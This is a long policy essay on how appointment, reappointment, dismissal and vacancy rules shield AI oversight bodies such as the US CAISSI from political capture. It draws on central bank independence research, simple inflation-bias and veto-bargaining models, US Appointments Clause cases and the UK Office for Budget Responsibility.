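# Appointment procedures that protect AI oversight bodies from political capture

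## Political capture and the steps of an appointment

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, regulates or advises on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A minister or president usually chooses its head, and the rules for appointing, keeping and removing that person affect how freely the body can report findings the government dislikes. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns within days of hiring him to run its AI testing centre, and in July his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In November the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still also serving as its acting director, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

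The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks among the centre's tasks. Two departures do not establish that anyone interfered with those tests, and judging whether anyone did requires a definition of interference.

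### What counts as capture

Political capture occurs when the government of the day controls a body for purposes other than the body's legal mandate. A government that could control a regulator but lets it do its job has not captured it, although the next government might.

Industry capture occurs when firms steer the body that supervises them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that repeatedly serves the industry over the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, presents this definition as more precise than the usual claims. AI testing is exposed to industry capture because institutes without legal powers need companies to cooperate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) treats this as a serious concern, but also argues that an institute can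 reasonably work closely with firms if other agencies do the regulating.

Political and industry capture can coincide. Before the crisis of 1997, Indonesian supervisors hesitated to act against banks with links to President Suharto's family, according to *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?* (Quintyn and Taylor, 2004). It is hard to say whether the banks or the president had captured the supervisors. The motive for Burns's removal is also unclear. *Third AI leader out in a year* (Straight Arrow News) attributed it to his ties to the AI company Anthropic. A government might want to cut such ties to prevent industry capture, but Anthropic was also in open dispute with the administration, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

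Elected governments are entitled to direct public bodies up to a point. Quintyn and Taylor draw the line between goals and means, with lawmakers setting the goals in a statute and regulators deciding how to reach them and answering for failure. Argentina's change of central bank governor in 2015 is a borderline case. The newly elected president, Mauricio Macri, declared the governor, Alejandro Vanoli, unqualified and nominated Federico Sturzenegger instead. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, count this as one of 50 politically motivated changes among the 132 changes of governor they studied at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. A defender of Macri could answer that voters had just asked for a different economic policy, and both views may be right. Forcing a governor out shows control, but whether the bank was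 then captured depends on how the new governor ran it.

A body's legal mandate is a workable standard for judging capture if a legislature wrote it. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes this way to judge industry capture, and treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The standard is less useful for a body like CAISI, which the Commerce Department itself set up in 2023 at President Biden's direction and refocused under President Trump. Because the department wrote the mandate, it can change it to cover whatever it wants the body to do.

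A regulator can fail through incompetence without anyone steering it. Carpenter and Moss complain that observers see capture behind almost any regulatory failure, and compare this to convicting a son of murder because neighbours had heard him quarrel with his father. Japan's finance ministry in the 1990s is hard to classify. It supervised banks poorly and their problems dragged on, yet Quintyn and Taylor think politicians probably put little direct pressure on it to keep weak banks open. Officials inside a ministry may guess what the minister wants without an order. But a charge of capture needs some evidence of intervention, such as an instruction, a threat or a telling choice of personnel, and not just a bad outcome.

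### Independence in law and in fact

Legal independence is the protection written in a body's statute, charter or founding documents. Actual independence is the degree to which the body makes decisions without instruction or fear of reprisal. The two can differ because no statute covers every case and officials do not always follow the statute when it does. Turkey's central bank had legal independence when President Erdoğan feuded with it over interest rates. One governor, Murat Uysal, lasted sixteen months from July 2019, and the next, Naci Ağbal, lasted a little over four.

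Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, offer a reason why better laws may not help. Reforms are hard to repeal, so a politician who loses one way to influence policy looks for another. They call this a "seesaw effect", a term from earlier work on policy reform. A finance minister who can no longer set interest rates can still try to choose the person who does. If this effect is real, a strong law makes the appointment more valuable to the politicians it was meant to restrain.

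Pressure also comes from legislators. In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, Jamison (2026) recounts members of the US Congress telling agency leaders "You belong to us", and argues that independence is a matter of degree. A procedure that moves power from a president to a committee chair may only change who applies the pressure.

### The chain of appointment

An appointment has eight steps: eligibility, search, nomination, consent, term, reappointment, dismissal and vacancy. A government can get a loyal head of the oversight body if any one of these steps has weak safeguards.

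*Eligibility* rules limit who may hold the post. They can require technical expertise, bar recent ministers, or cap the number of board members from one political party (a party limit). Where the rules are loose, a government can appoint its own members directly. In Greece in 2014, for example, Yannis Stournaras went from finance minister to central bank governor shortly after a cabinet reshuffle. But a ban on ministers would miss most loyalists. In data from Bolhuis and colleagues, 22 percent of governors who took office through politically motivated changes had been ministers, compared with 18 percent of those who took office through routine changes. The difference in current party membership was much larger, at 30 percent versus 4 percent, but some of that gap probably arises because the researchers judged motives partly from press reports about such connections.

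The next step is the *search* for candidates. Some countries give it to a selection panel, which screens or shortlists candidates before the formal appointer chooses. A panel protects against political capture less than it appears to if the minister picks its members or may ignore its list.

At *nomination*, someone puts forward a single name, and loyalty can openly influence the choice. Ioannidou and colleagues call an appointment politically motivated when it favours a candidate more loyal to the appointer than committed to the institution's mandate. In 2023, Javier Milei, then president-elect of Argentina, picked an ally of his future economy minister to run the central bank. Loyalty is harder to spot when the candidate also has excellent credentials, so a government that understands this will look for someone with both.

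*Consent* gives another person or body a veto over the appointment. Quintyn and Taylor recommend involving two government bodies, especially in dismissals. They add that central bank independence is likely to thrive only where at least two veto holders want different things, so a parliament controlled by the president's party may offer little protection. Advice is weaker than a veto because the appointer can ignore it. In 2000 the Czech president, Václav Havel, passed over the government's recommendations for the central bank and appointed Zdeněk Tůma, whom the press linked to Havel's allies.

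The length of the *term* determines how often the government gets to choose. During an eight-year administration, a four-year post will open twice and an eight-year post once. On a board, staggered terms end at different dates, so the seats open one at a time.

*Reappointment* gives a government influence over an official it has not dismissed and perhaps could not dismiss. For two decades, every governor of the Reserve Bank of India had received a two-year extension after an initial three-year term. Raghuram Rajan did not get one in 2016, after weeks of public attacks on him. The government did not have to break a law or cut his term short, and Bolhuis and colleagues could tell that the change was political only by reading news from the preceding months. Reappointment also gives a government influence during the first term, since a head who hopes for a second has a reason to please it.

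The rules on *dismissal* range from at-will removal, where the government need give no reason, to for-cause removal, which is allowed only on grounds stated in law, such as neglect of duty. Even under a strict rule, officials can be pressured to resign. Greek prosecutors brought a case against Stournaras's wife, who was found not guilty years later, and many observers read it as an attempt to push the governor out. Not every scandal involving a governor is political, however. Philipp Hildebrand left the Swiss National Bank in 2012 over his wife's currency purchase, and Bolhuis and colleagues count the change as non-political, citing the fact that his deputy succeeded him.

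Finally, whether a long *vacancy* hurts or suits the government depends on the default outcome, meaning who runs the body if nobody agrees on an appointment. If an acting head (a temporary leader who has not gone through the normal procedure) can serve for months, the government can avoid the consent stage by nominating no one. Acting heads also have reason to avoid displeasing the government if they want the permanent job or hold another post from which it can remove them at will. The Commerce Department told Axios in July that it expected to name a director of CAISSI within weeks, but the post was still open four months later.

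### Why a government would tie its own hands

The best-known answer comes from monetary policy. In Bolhuis and colleagues' summary of Robert Barro and David Gordon's 1983 argument, a government with an election ahead promises low inflation and then has an incentive to break the promise, because surprise inflation briefly raises output. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that once people have believed the announcement, the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy to carry out.

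A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that each percentage point of inflation above what people expected raises output one percent above normal. The government would like zero inflation and output 2 percent above normal, and it measures its loss as

L = π² + (y − 2)²

where π is inflation and y is output above normal, both in percent. If people expect zero inflation and the government delivers it, output stays normal and the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. If instead the government lets inflation rise to 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent too and the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2. So it breaks the promise. People notice and come to expect 1 percent, at which point the government's best choice is 1.5. When they expect 1.5, its best choice is 1.75. The process settles at 2 percent, where a further surprise no longer pays. Output is back to normal, inflation is 2 percent, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, double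 what the kept promise would have cost. That extra inflation is the "inflation bias".

Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, from 1985, was to give the decision to a "conservative" central banker, someone who cares more about inflation relative to output than society does. If the banker in the example puts a quarter of the government's weight on output, inflation settles at 0.5 percent. The loss by the government's own measure is then 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, almost as low as under a promise that everyone believes. But such a banker does less to stabilize output after an economic shock, so Rogoff did not want the banker to care about inflation alone.

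The remedy depends on the banker staying in the job. If people see even odds that the government will replace the banker with a loyalist who shares its weights, expected inflation rises to about 1.1 percent. If the banker then stays and inflation comes in at about 0.6 percent, output falls roughly half a percent below normal. In this model the doubt does damage even when no dismissal follows, which gives a government a reason to want credible rules on appointment and removal before it is tempted to replace the banker.

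Quintyn and Taylor extend the reasoning to bank supervision. Closing a failing bank is unpopular now but saves money later, so politicians press supervisors to wait. The same pressure could arise with AI if a government that has promised strict testing learns just before an election that a leading domestic model has failed. The parallel is looser because AI oversight has no measure like the inflation rate to show afterwards that the government broke its promise.

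### The objection, and three comparisons

Limiting a government's control over an agency also limits the control of the voters who chose that government. An independent agency can pursue an agenda the majority rejects, and critics have called such agencies a "fourth branch of government" that escapes the checks on the other three. Quintyn and Taylor think this fear is exaggerated but accept that independence calls for accountability. They also note that a supervisor who revokes a bank's licence uses the state's coercive power against private citizens, while a central banker setting interest rates does not. A regulator able to block the release of an AI model would also hold coercive power. World Bank researchers found that independence from government can backfire where bank supervisors are very powerful, and they suspect the reason is capture by the private sector.

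AI oversight bodies are too new to show which appointment procedures work, so the evidence has to come from older institutions. Central banks provide the most, because nearly every country has one and researchers can check a governor's record against monthly inflation figures. Public broadcasters work in public, and a government that controls the board can see the benefit in news coverage, but there is no agreed measure of whether that coverage is fair. Nuclear regulators weigh technical evidence about accidents that seldom happen, often while another part of the same government promotes the industry. AI testing probably resembles nuclear regulation most closely, because the work is technical, much of it happens out of public sight, and an outsider would struggle to notice that someone had softened a finding.

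## Central bank laws and the governors they produce

Most countries have strengthened their central bank laws since the 1980s, largely to keep politicians out of monetary policy. Researchers who compared the laws with the governors found that governments had not started appointing more independent governors, as they should have if the laws worked as intended. They also found some signs that appointments became more political where the bank had gained real power.

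### How researchers score a law

An index of legal independence scores a central bank's statute from 0 (no independence) to 1. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the classic one in 1992, covering 68 countries from 1950 to 1989. Four of its 16 criteria concern the governor: who appoints them, how long their term is, on what grounds they can be dismissed, and whether they may hold another office. A 1991 index by Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini mostly uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the term exceeds five years, and omits dismissal.

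Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, merges the two and extends them to 42 criteria and 155 countries, with laws going back to 1923. Romelli (2024), in *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, lists the points for each possible answer. For the governor, the main ones are:

| Rule | Full marks | In between | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The bank's board or private shareholders (1.00) | Joint council of bank, executive and legislature (0.75); legislature (0.50); cabinet collectively (0.25) | One or more members of the executive |
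| Term | Over 8 years (1.00) | 6 to 8 years (0.75); 5 years (0.50); 4 years (0.25) | Under 4 years, or no fixed term |
| Reappointment | Not allowed (1.00) | At most two consecutive terms (0.50) | Allowed |
| Dismissal | No clause on dismissal (1.00) | Only for non-policy reasons (0.83); bank's board decides (0.67); legislature decides (0.50 or 0.33); executive, for policy reasons (0.17) | Executive, at its discretion |

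Suppose a finance minister alone appoints the governor, for a renewable six-year term, and can dismiss only for misconduct. That law scores 0, 0.75, 0 and 0.83, an average of about 0.4. These rules have little effect on the overall index, which averages six groups of questions. The governor and board group contains fourteen questions, so each counts for 1/84 of the total. Moving from at-will to for-cause removal of the governor therefore adds only about 0.01 to a country's score. Making price stability the bank's main objective, where the law had not mentioned it, adds 0.17 because that question is a group by itself. For a study of appointment rules, the score for the governor and board group alone (the governance score) is the better measure.

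Some of the scoring is debatable. A law with no clause on dismissal scores higher than one that allows dismissal only for misconduct, although a government might read the missing clause as permission to dismiss. There are also no separate questions on several steps of an appointment, including the search for candidates, a second body's consent to a nomination, and the use of acting heads.

### How they judge the governor

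The oldest measure of a central bank's actual independence is the turnover of its governors. If the legal term is five years and governors last two, someone is probably pushing them out. Low turnover is harder to interpret. Ioannidou and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 version of their study that a subservient governor may also stay long. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found in 2014 that governors affiliated with the party in power last longer.

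A raw turnover rate mixes political changes of governor with harmless ones. Vuletin and Zhu improved on it in 2011 by separating premature removals and replacements by government allies from routine changes at the end of a term. Bolhuis and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that only the political kinds of turnover raised inflation.

Ioannidou and colleagues studied 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between January 1985 and January 2020, assessing each governor on three pass-or-fail criteria. Governors failed the executive ties criterion if their last job before appointment was in the executive branch, or if they had a known link to the ruling party or a relative in it. More than half failed, mostly because of party links. Thirty-seven percent failed the press criterion, meaning that English-language newspapers described their appointment as political. For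 the expert criterion, the researchers asked 587 academic economists whether each governor in their country had been politically independent when appointed, and 262 replied. Thirty-nine percent of governors failed this criterion.

Miguel Ángel Fernández Ordóñez, for example, who became governor of the Bank of Spain in 2006, scores 0 on ties because his wife was a deputy for the governing Socialists in Madrid's regional assembly. He scores another 0 for press coverage, which the researchers list among their examples of political appointments. They do not publish the experts' verdicts on individual governors. To calculate each verdict, they subtract the "no" answers from the "yes" answers, divide by all answers, and pass the governor if the result is above zero. If three Spanish economists had said yes, two no, and one "I do not know", the result would be 1/6, a pass. If one of the three had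 said no instead, it would be −1/6, a fail.

The governor independence index is the average of the three criteria, so Fernández Ordóñez scores either 1/3 or 0, and one economist's opinion could decide which. The researchers also use a strict version, in which a governor scores 1 only by meeting all three criteria, so he scores 0 whatever the experts thought.

The choice of version matters more for someone like Chris Stals, who became governor of the South African Reserve Bank in 1989. He had spent 30 years at the bank before becoming director-general of the finance ministry in 1985. The press treated him as a technocrat, but the ministry job probably counts as an executive tie. If so, he scores 0 on the strict index, the same as a party loyalist, and 1/3 or 2/3 on the additive one. Anyone who thinks a career official can move from a ministry to a bank without becoming the minister's ally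 will prefer the additive version. Across the sample, the additive index averages 0.55 and the strict one 0.32.

The index seems to measure something real. Governors who scored one standard deviation (0.37) higher had about a 32 percent lower risk of leaving early. The surveyed economists also tended to say, with hindsight, that higher-scoring governors had behaved more independently in office, and this holds when the researchers leave the expert criterion out of the index.

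### Stronger laws without more independent governors

Governors in the United Kingdom and Australia score much better than the law would suggest, and those in Bolivia and Venezuela much worse. Comparing countries could therefore mislead, because strong formal rules may be most common where informal respect for the central bank is weak, so Ioannidou and colleagues compare each country with itself over time.

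They find no link. If a country's legal score rises by 0.2, about one standard deviation, they estimate that the next governor scores only 0.01 higher. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.07 lower to 0.09 higher, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. The result is the same for rich and poorer countries, for each of the three criteria, and for the strict index. The same crisis might have prompted both a new law and a political appointment, so the researchers also predict each country's law from its neighbours' reforms, and again find no link. Bolhuis and colleagues, using different data, report that politically motivated changes of governor are no less common where the law is stronger.

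The study combines appointment, term and dismissal rules into one governance score, which has no clear link with the governors' independence either. A useful rule and a harmful one could cancel each other out in that score. Separate results for each type of rule would be the most useful to someone designing an appointment procedure, but the study does not report them.

The 2023 version contains one hint about dismissal. One of its six criteria was whether the succession had been normal, meaning that the natural successor took over from someone who had not been forced out or refused a second term. Among banks that set their own policy, those with better governance scores more often had normal successions but did worse on ties, education, experience and the experts' opinion. Ioannidou and colleagues conclude that limits on dismissal work and that politicians get around them by choosing different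 people.

In the current version, too, the relation between governance scores and governors' independence changes once a bank has the power to set monetary policy. Before that reform, there is no clear relation. Afterwards, a governance score 0.1 higher goes with a governor whose independence score is about 0.14 lower. All three criteria show the same pattern, although the evidence from the experts is weaker. The researchers caution against attributing this to policy independence alone, because reforms tend to happen together and a similar pattern follows reforms that gave banks control of their own finances.

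### The seesaw effect

The seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one means of influence look for another, could explain this pattern. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubin and James Robinson coined the term in 2008 and expected the effect where a reform leaves the balance of political power largely unchanged.

When a finance minister sets interest rates and the central bank governor only carries out the decision, the minister has little reason to care who the governor is. If a reform gives the bank control over rates, the governor's views matter, but a minister who can dismiss the governor at will can easily undo a bad choice. If the governor also has a long term and can be removed only for cause, the appointment becomes the minister's best chance to influence interest rates for years. On this account, governments choose loyalists only when the governor has both policy power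 and job security, which is the combination that Ioannidou and colleagues find in the data. Their estimates also imply that where the governance score was below about 0.4, policy independence was associated with more independent governors than before.

The pool of candidates may also change. Ioannidou and colleagues cite Paul Tucker's argument that governments want governors who share their preferences, and add that people committed to the bank's independence may not apply as a result.

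The causation could also run the other way, with political appointments leading to stronger laws. A government that has just installed an ally, or is about to, has good reason to strengthen the protections for the post, because they will shield that person from the next government. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be true in different countries. Either way, long terms and limits on dismissal protect a loyalist as well as they protect an independent official.

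Outside pressure seems to help. In the five years before a country joined the European Union, stronger laws were associated with more independent appointments, or at least with less political ones than elsewhere. The European Union was watching candidate countries, and they had a large reward at stake. They were also making many other reforms, which may explain part of the effect.

Ioannidou and colleagues report the same for countries under an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, but this result deserves little weight. Only about 1 percent of the appointments, roughly three, were made under such a programme. The estimated effect is also implausibly large, with a coefficient of almost 8 for an index that runs from 0 to 1.

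### Populists and the law

The seesaw argument depends on laws being hard to reverse, which is only partly true. Romelli counts 370 reforms of central bank laws between 1923 and 2023, and 91 of them reduced independence. From 2016 on, though, he finds 35 reforms that increased independence and only seven that reduced it.

Using data for about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan (2026) found that when populist rhetoric rises within a country, the central bank's legal independence tends to be weaker, by 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index and 11.7 on another. They found no sign that populists dismiss more governors early, although they had expected this might happen. Their explanation is that a dismissal is visible and can frighten investors, while public attacks or a quiet change in the law may achieve as much.

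Governments can also quietly influence a central bank through appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues find that governors chosen by populist governments score about 0.17 lower on the independence index than those chosen by other governments. Someone who watches only for dismissals would miss both these appointments and the changes in the law.

### Turkey, 2019 to 2021

After a major reform of Turkey's central bank law in 2001, new governors took office at five-year intervals, in April 2006, 2011 and 2016. President Erdoğan had dismissed the last of them, Murat Çetinkaya, by July 2019, and his next two successors, Murat Uysal and Naci Ağbal, by March 2021. The dismissals followed disagreements over whether lower interest rates cause higher inflation.

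Counting governor turnover makes the break obvious, but only after it has happened. In 2018, the same count would have shown nearly two decades of orderly change.

The case fits the seesaw effect badly. Appointing an ally is supposed to make dismissal unnecessary, yet Uysal and Ağbal both took office and lost their jobs during the dispute. Perhaps Erdoğan misjudged them, or perhaps running the bank changed their minds. A president who can easily dismiss governors can also choose them carelessly, since he can replace any who disappoint him. A better selection procedure would not have kept Ağbal in office, because he needed protection from dismissal.

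Turkey is the best-known recent example of interference, but it plays almost no part in the results of Ioannidou and colleagues, whose list of Turkish governors stops with Çetinkaya's appointment in 2016. Bolhuis and colleagues cover the later years, including an exit that is hard to classify. Governor Erkan resigned in February 2024 after a newspaper claimed that her father had interfered in the bank's work. Bolhuis and colleagues count her resignation as non-political because it had nothing to do with changing the bank's policy and her deputy succeeded her. A sceptic might still question any resignation so soon after the president had removed three governors.

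### What followed political appointments

Bolhuis and colleagues studied what happens to the economy after a politically motivated change of governor. They first classified each of the 132 changes as routine if it followed the normal rules and the news contained no hint of friction with the government or of favouritism. All three researchers then independently read the coverage of the remaining changes. They set aside those they agreed were due to a personal scandal and classified the rest as political.

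Governors who left in a political transition had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. Those who came in through political transitions were less likely to have worked mainly in central banking (32 percent, compared with 56 percent after routine transitions) and three times as likely to be "unorthodox", which in this study means, for example, being willing to coordinate with the finance ministry or to finance the government.

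The researchers followed each economy for two years after the announcement and compared it with countries that had no change of governor around that time. They controlled for recent movements in inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate. After political transitions, short-term interest rates fell, while inflation and expected inflation rose. Growth also picked up for a while. After routine transitions, interest rates did not move notably. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but the direction of the effects matches what the theory of inflation bias predicts.

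Professional forecasters expected politically appointed governors to respond less strongly to inflation. When they expected inflation to rise by one percentage point, they expected a routinely appointed governor to raise the interest rate by 0.73 points and a politically appointed one to raise it by about 0.5. An unexpected rise in inflation also damaged confidence more under political appointees. For each percentage point of surprise, forecasters raised their inflation forecasts for the year ahead by 0.79 points, compared with 0.36 under other governors.

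Long-term inflation expectations are the best sign of whether people still trust the bank. These forecasts are published too rarely for the monthly method, so Bolhuis and colleagues compared each case with a weighted mix of countries whose inflation had previously followed a similar path. Two years after a political transition that brought in an unorthodox governor, expected inflation five years ahead was about one percentage point higher than in the comparison group. When the political appointee was orthodox, expected inflation hardly moved. Long-term growth expectations did not rise in either case, so forecasters did not expect the looser policy to make the country richer.

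Some of the gap between orthodox and unorthodox governors may come from how they were labelled. The researchers classified governors from newspaper articles about their whole term, which a language model had collected. A governor who let inflation rise would be more likely to be labelled unorthodox for that reason. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that political appointments do little lasting harm if the person has conventional views.

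Ioannidou and colleagues find a similar association over whole terms. Inflation was about 24 percent lower under governors who were one standard deviation more independent, for instance 7.6 percent instead of 10. (They convert this to 0.46 percentage points, but seem to have used the average of the logarithm of inflation, so the relative figure is more reliable.) Sovereign debt crises were also about four percentage points less likely under these governors.

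The association with inflation disappears in countries whose central bank had an explicit inflation target. If everyone can see the target and the result, it may matter less who the governor is. AI oversight bodies have no such target to restrain their leaders.

### Reverse causation, coding and a few countries

High inflation or a looming debt crisis may tempt a government to install an ally, in which case the economic trouble causes the appointment. Ioannidou and colleagues acknowledge that their results on inflation and crises fit this reading too. When they allow for high inflation under the previous governor, the association stays the same size but becomes less certain. They also shuffled the independence scores among all governors 1,000 times, and only about 5 percent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. This is evidence only against luck. They also take it as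 evidence against hidden differences between countries, but shuffling scores across the whole sample also breaks any link between scores and countries. A country with both chronic inflation and chronic patronage would therefore help the study pass this test.

Financial markets offer a cleaner test because little else has time to change in the few days around an announcement. Government bonds gained about 0.12 percent more over eleven days when the new governor scored one standard deviation higher. This estimate is based on 50 appointments and is only marginally significant. It also excludes appointments made after the previous governor left early, which are often the most political. Exchange rates showed no clear reaction.

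Bolhuis and colleagues have the better answer to reverse causation. In their data, inflation and interest rates moved no differently before political transitions than before routine ones. They should have moved differently if rising inflation were prompting the government to act. Exchange rates did shift in advance, and the researchers warn that their exchange rate results may be biased. No statistical control can rule out another problem, which is that part of the apparent effect of a new governor may come from the government's determination to lower interest rates. Such a government might have got lower rates by pressuring the old governor, and Scheurer and colleagues note that central banks often give in to pressure.

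The coding depends on judgement at every stage. Bolhuis and colleagues count a disputed early exit as political unless all three researchers attribute it to a scandal. In the other study, economists gave their opinions in 2020 on appointments dating back to 1985, and few people can recall what they thought of a governor before seeing how the governor turned out. Random errors of this kind would weaken any link between laws and governors, so they could help explain why the study finds none. They are less likely to explain the negative link that appears after banks gain policy independence.

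Press archives are fuller for recent years, when laws are also stronger, so a researcher would find more reports of political appointments under strong laws even if the appointments themselves had not changed. The 2023 version of the study allowed for changes common to all countries from decade to decade. The negative link remained overall but did not appear for the press criterion, which is mildly reassuring because the overall result then depended on the other sources.

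The evidence also depends heavily on a small number of countries. Only 25 of the 57 in the study by Ioannidou and colleagues had a legal reform that counted as major, so at most 25 can show how appointments changed after policy independence. The apparent precision of that result also varies widely as the researchers add controls, which often happens when an estimate depends on a few countries. In the study by Bolhuis and colleagues, four emerging economies made at least three quarters of their changes of governor for political reasons, while eleven of the 28 economies made none for such reasons. The findings on unorthodox governors come from at most 18 transitions.

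Only five of the 50 political transitions took place in advanced economies, so the harm that such appointments do is much better documented for emerging markets than for countries like the United States or Britain. The lack of a link between laws and governors holds in developed countries too, where Ioannidou and colleagues studied 115 appointments.

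## Who nominates and who can refuse

Romelli's index of central bank laws does not cover whether a second body must consent to an appointment, so the evidence on vetoes comes from bargaining models and the records of particular procedures.

The simplest rule lets one person or department choose, as the US Commerce Department does with the director of CAISI. Other rules let the executive nominate but require the consent of a legislature or one of its committees. If a selection panel draws up a shortlist, the appointer may be required to choose from it or may be free to ignore it. In some countries the legislature elects the members, often by a supermajority such as three fifths, so that one party cannot fill every seat.

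### A bargain over one post

Suppose every candidate to head a regulator is rated on a scale from 0 (very strict) to 10 (very lenient). The president wants a 9, and the senator whose vote completes a majority wants a 5. Each prefers candidates closer to their own position. The president makes one nomination, and the senate accepts or refuses it.

The same senate veto can lead to different appointments, depending on who runs the agency after a refusal. Suppose the deciding member of the senate is at 5 on a policy scale, and the law lets an acting head at 8 run the agency. The member gains nothing by refusing a nominee at 8, so the president gets 8. If the old head, at 4, instead stays on until a successor arrives, the member is only 1 point from the old head and will refuse anyone above 6. The president prefers 6 to 4 and nominates someone at 6.

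Other rules work the same way. If the senators spread evenly from 0 to 10, a rule that requires three fifths to consent makes the senator at 4 decisive, because everyone from 4 upwards must agree. A rule that requires three fifths to block makes the senator at 6 decisive. The results are:

| Rule | Acting head at 8 takes over | Old head at 4 stays on |
|---|---|---|
| President chooses alone | 9 | 9 |
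| President nominates, senate majority must consent | 8 | 6 |
| Senate majority nominates, president must consent | 8 | 5 |
| President nominates, three fifths can block | 8 | 8 |
| President nominates, three fifths must consent | 8 | 4 |

When the acting head is the default, every kind of veto gives the same result, which is only one point better for the senate than having no veto. That gain disappears if the president can also choose the acting head. When the old head is the default, the results vary widely between veto rules. The strictest rule produces a stalemate because the senator at 4 already has the ideal regulator and will reject any replacement.

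The value of a veto depends on what happens if a nominee is refused. In Snyder and Weingast's model (*The American System of Shared Powers*, 2000), the president and Senate first bargain over a target policy for a board, then try to reach it through their choice of the median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side. They can replace a member only when a term ends or someone resigns, so the model predicts which vacancies will change policy. If five members hold policy positions of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, replacing the member at 2 can move the median from 5 to as far as 7, but replacing the member at 8 with one at 9 leaves the median at 5.

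Snyder and Weingast tested the model on every appointment to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) from 1949 to 1988 and report a very good fit. The NLRB rules on disputes between employers and unions, so its members' views probably fit on a single scale better than the views of people who judge the safety of an AI model would.

The example also assumes that the president wants someone to run the agency. A president who would rather see it idle can nominate nobody, and a body that can only refuse nominees cannot make the president name one.

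### What the US Constitution allows

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution limits how Congress can divide the power to appoint federal officers. The president nominates principal officers, and the Senate must consent. For inferior officers, Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department make the appointment without Senate consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2025), the main difference between the two classes is that a Senate-confirmed official must direct an inferior officer's work at some level.

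In 2021 the Supreme Court held that certain patent judges, whom a department head had appointed, had been acting as principal officers because nobody else in the executive branch could review their rulings. The Court fixed this by letting the director of the patent office review them. The decision complicates the design of an independent regulator, because a head whose decisions nobody in the executive may overrule probably has to be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If a department appoints the head alone, a superior has to keep some control over the work.

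Congress cannot always make the choice itself either. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Election Commission could not make rules or bring enforcement suits while congressional leaders picked some of its members. The commission could still collect and publish information, because the Court saw this as helping Congress with its own work. Congressional leaders might therefore be allowed to appoint members of a body that only tested AI models and reported the results.

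The US Supreme Court has not settled whether a binding shortlist is lawful for a federal regulator. The president must choose six members of Puerto Rico's financial oversight board from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Court upheld this in 2020, but only because the board's duties were mainly local, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause did not apply to its members.

Presidents have also found ways around the Senate. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes how some used recess appointments, which need no Senate consent, to install people while the parties were deadlocked. Congress also lets the president name acting officials to many vacant posts. A board with vacancies, however, may be left unable to act. In 2010 the Supreme Court threw out decisions that the NLRB had made with too few members, and *Preserving the Appointments Safety Valve*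 (2011) cites the case as an example of the harm slow confirmations cause.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate consent among the tools that Congress still has. If a commission needs a quorum to act, the Senate could stop it from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. Threatening to do so gives the Senate leverage only over a president who wants the commission to act, since one who wants less regulation would welcome the inaction.

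### A committee with a real veto

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes the official forecasts for the British government's budget, and an optimistic forecast would give the chancellor (the finance minister) more room to spend. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the chancellor appoints the chair and two other senior members, but only with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The OBR itself nominates at least two further members. The chancellor may be able to reject these nominees but cannot propose others.

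The committee must also consent before the chancellor dismisses the chair or either of the two senior members. The Act limits dismissal to listed grounds, such as misconduct and long absence, but these include being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. A determined chancellor could interpret those words very broadly, so the need for the committee's consent is important. The US could not easily copy this rule, because in 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster.

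The committee's position is also stronger because the OBR can keep working without a chair. Richard Hughes resigned as chair in December 2025 after the OBR accidentally published its budget documents early. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) confirms that the two remaining senior members then led the office. Under the Act, a vacancy does not invalidate the office's work. Both members had needed the Treasury Committee's consent for their own appointments, so the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, could not get a friendlier OBR by leaving the chair empty.

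Reeves could still put the committee under time pressure. The Treasury advertised the post in February 2026, and she nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel in June, hoping to have him in place for the autumn budget. The committee had previously asked for four and a half months' notice before a senior member leaves, so that the chancellor would have time to find another candidate if it refused the first. Hughes's sudden exit made that much notice impossible, but the committee got only three weeks before the hearing and complained of the Treasury's "leisurely approach", according to Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026). It questioned Haskel on 15 July and consented the next day.

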